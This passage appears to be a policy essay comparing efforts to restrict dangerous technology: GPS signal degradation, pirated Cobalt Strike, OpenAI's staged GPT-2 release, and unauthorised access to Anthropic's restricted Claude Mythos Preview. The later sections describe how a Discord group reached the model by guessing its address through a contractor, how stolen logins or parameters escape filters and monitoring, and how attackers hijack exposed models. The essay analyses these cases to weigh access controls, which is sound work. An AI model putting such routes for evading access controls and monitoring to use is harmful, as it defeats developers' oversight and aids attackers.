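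Civilians also found a way around the error. A company could put a receiver at a precisely surveyed location, where it knew the true distance to each satellite. If the signal made a satellite seem 60 metres too far away, the company broadcast that error and nearby receivers subtracted it. The National Research Council reported in 1995 that such services routinely achieved an accuracy of about one metre in most populated parts of the world, far better than the military signal on its own. The Coast Guard and the Federal Aviation Administration were planning correction systems too, so the government was paying both to degrade the signal and to correct it.

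The Pentagon argued that Selective Availability still had military value, because corrections took more effort and skill to use than the plain signal, and American forces could jam or destroy the stations. The council's committee replied that an enemy able to operate GPS-guided weapons could also use corrections. Someone could set up a small station in less than an hour, and its signal would be hard to detect. Filters on AI models raise the same question of whether a restriction stops dangerous users. They mostly stop people who lack the skill or motivation to find a substitute, and with GPS the dangerous users were the most likely to have both.

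The degradation created a market for correction equipment and services, where American manufacturers had an early advantage. The National Research Council expected foreign competitors to catch up within one or two years. It also cited a forecast that the GPS equipment market would reach $64 billion by 2004 without the degradation and $42 billion with it. That forecast is poor evidence of what the policy cost. The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) put the market at only $8 billion and projected that it would pass $16 billion within three years, even with the degradation gone. The two sources may define the market differently, but the gap between their figures is larger than the $22 billion effect.

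The US military could degrade the GPS signal, which also gave countries that depended on it a reason to build their own systems. Pace, Frost and colleagues (1995), in *A Policy Direction for the Global Positioning System*, warned that foreign alternatives would appear if the United States became an unreliable steward of GPS. Russia's GLONASS already broadcast a signal without deliberate errors. A British government adviser drew a similar lesson from the banks' lack of access to Mythos.

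The National Research Council recommended in 1995 that the military stop degrading the GPS signal immediately. In 1996 President Clinton promised to end the policy by 2006, and it ended at midnight on 1 May 2000. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000), Clinton cited assessments that ending it would have minimal impact on national security. The military had also shown that it could deny GPS to an enemy in one region without affecting users elsewhere.

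Civilian receivers became more accurate overnight, with no new equipment. At a test station in Kentucky, 95% of position readings fell within 45.0 metres of the centre before the change and within 6.3 metres after it, according to *Data From the First Week*. In 2007, the government decided to buy new satellites without the feature, which made the change permanent (*Selective Availability*).

GPS satellites receive nothing from the people who use their signal, so the military couldn't distinguish an airline from an enemy missile and had to degrade the signal for both. The military needed years to develop a more targeted option. An AI developer sees every request and can block individual accounts from the start, though it still has to work out which ones are dangerous.

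### Pirated copies of Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike imitates an attacker inside a company's network so that the company's defenders can practise detecting and stopping one. It is sold to professional penetration testers, and its seller vets the buyers. It dates from 2012, and the security company Fortra bought it in 2020. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* reports that criminals downloaded pirated copies from illegal marketplaces. They avoided both the price and the vetting, and once the copies were circulating, raising the price or tightening the vetting could not have prevented this.

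Microsoft describes how attackers used a pirated copy against Ireland's public health service in 2021. By the time they demanded a ransom, they had taken over more than 80% of its computer systems and forced the organisation of over 100,000 people offline. Over two years, criminals used pirated copies to try to infect roughly 1.5 million devices.

A coordinated response began in 2023, eleven years after the product's release. SANS's *Microsoft, Health-ISAC, and Fortra Aim to Thwart Misuse of Cobalt Strike* (2023) reports that the two companies and a health-sector security group obtained a court order allowing them to seize internet domains that criminals used with the software. Fortra later published these results:

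| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised copies observed in use | Down 80% in two years |
| Malicious domains seized | More than 200 |
| Internet addresses flagged in a police operation in July 2024 | 690, in 27 countries |
| Flagged addresses taken down | 593 (86%) |
| Average time from detection to takedown | Under one week in the United States, under two weeks worldwide |

This suggests a seller can recover some control after a leak if it has help from courts, police and hosting companies. But the figures come from Fortra, which has an interest in showing its product is safe to sell. They also count only the copies investigators could see, so some of the fall may be due to criminals hiding their copies better or switching to other tools. Fortra doesn't report whether the number of successful attacks fell.

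The comparison with AI models depends on what leaks. Cobalt Strike runs on the criminals' computers, so investigators have to find each copy and persuade someone to disconnect it. Mythos runs on servers its developer controls. In June, Anthropic complied with the government's order by disabling the model for all its customers, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). A stolen login would therefore stop working as soon as Anthropic closed the account. If someone stole the model's parameters, however, Anthropic would be in Fortra's position, because the thief could run the model without filters or monitoring and Anthropic couldn't switch it off.

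### OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2

OpenAI restricted a language model in 2019, before it had customers to vet. In February it announced GPT-2, a program that continued any text a user gave it, but published only a small version. It withheld the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, because it worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages, ending with the largest in November.

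By August, two recent graduates of Brown University had trained and published their own model of the same size, so outsiders took about six months to match the restricted version. OpenAI had described its method and the computing power was affordable, which gave the graduates an advantage that nobody copying Mythos would have.

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the parameters on its own servers and admitted customers from a waiting list, which it dropped in November 2021. Meta offered researchers a model of the same size in May 2022, almost two years after GPT-3 appeared. OpenAI's lead lasted longer than it had with GPT-2, probably because GPT-3 cost far more to train. Hosting the model also let OpenAI monitor customers and cut them off, which it couldn't do with the published versions of GPT-2.

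### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

Outsiders were using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. The Next Web, citing a Bloomberg report, describes a small group that met in a private channel on the chat service Discord to collect information about unreleased AI models. The group found the model by guessing its web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses. Fortune (2026) adds that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group used knowledge of Anthropic's practices from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training start-up.

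Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the Discord group got access to the model before CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. Stricter vetting of Project Glasswing's members wouldn't have kept the group out, because it got in through a supplier's systems rather than through a customer.

The group still had access two weeks later, when Bloomberg published its report. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorised access" and had no evidence of an effect on its own systems. It isn't clear whether Anthropic had noticed the group before journalists asked. If it hadn't, the case weakens the main argument for hosting a dangerous model, since a developer can cut off only the users it detects.

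Bloomberg reported that the group hadn't used the model for cyberattacks, but the public is more likely to hear about harmless intruders than dangerous ones. This group gave a reporter screenshots and a live demonstration, which a criminal or a spy would not have done. In June, US officials suspected that a China-linked group had also gained access to Mythos, but no public evidence yet settles whether it did.

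Leaks also become more likely as a developer approves more customers. If each approved organisation independently had a 1% chance of leaking access in a given month (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak that month would be 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. The developer can reduce the damage by closing leaks quickly, for example by requiring users to replace their login keys every week.

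Criminals already have tools for stealing access to ordinary AI models. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports that attackers built an AI agent that takes over models left exposed online and uses them to steal passwords and other credentials and to mine cryptocurrency. The report doesn't involve a restricted model, but attackers could use the same methods to steal an approved customer's login, which would be worth more to them than a login for the public version.

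A stolen login is less durable than a pirated copy of Cobalt Strike, but in some ways more useful. The pirated copies were old versions, whereas an intruder on an approved account gets every new model as soon as the customer does. Closing the account ends that access, but the intruder keeps any exploits already saved.
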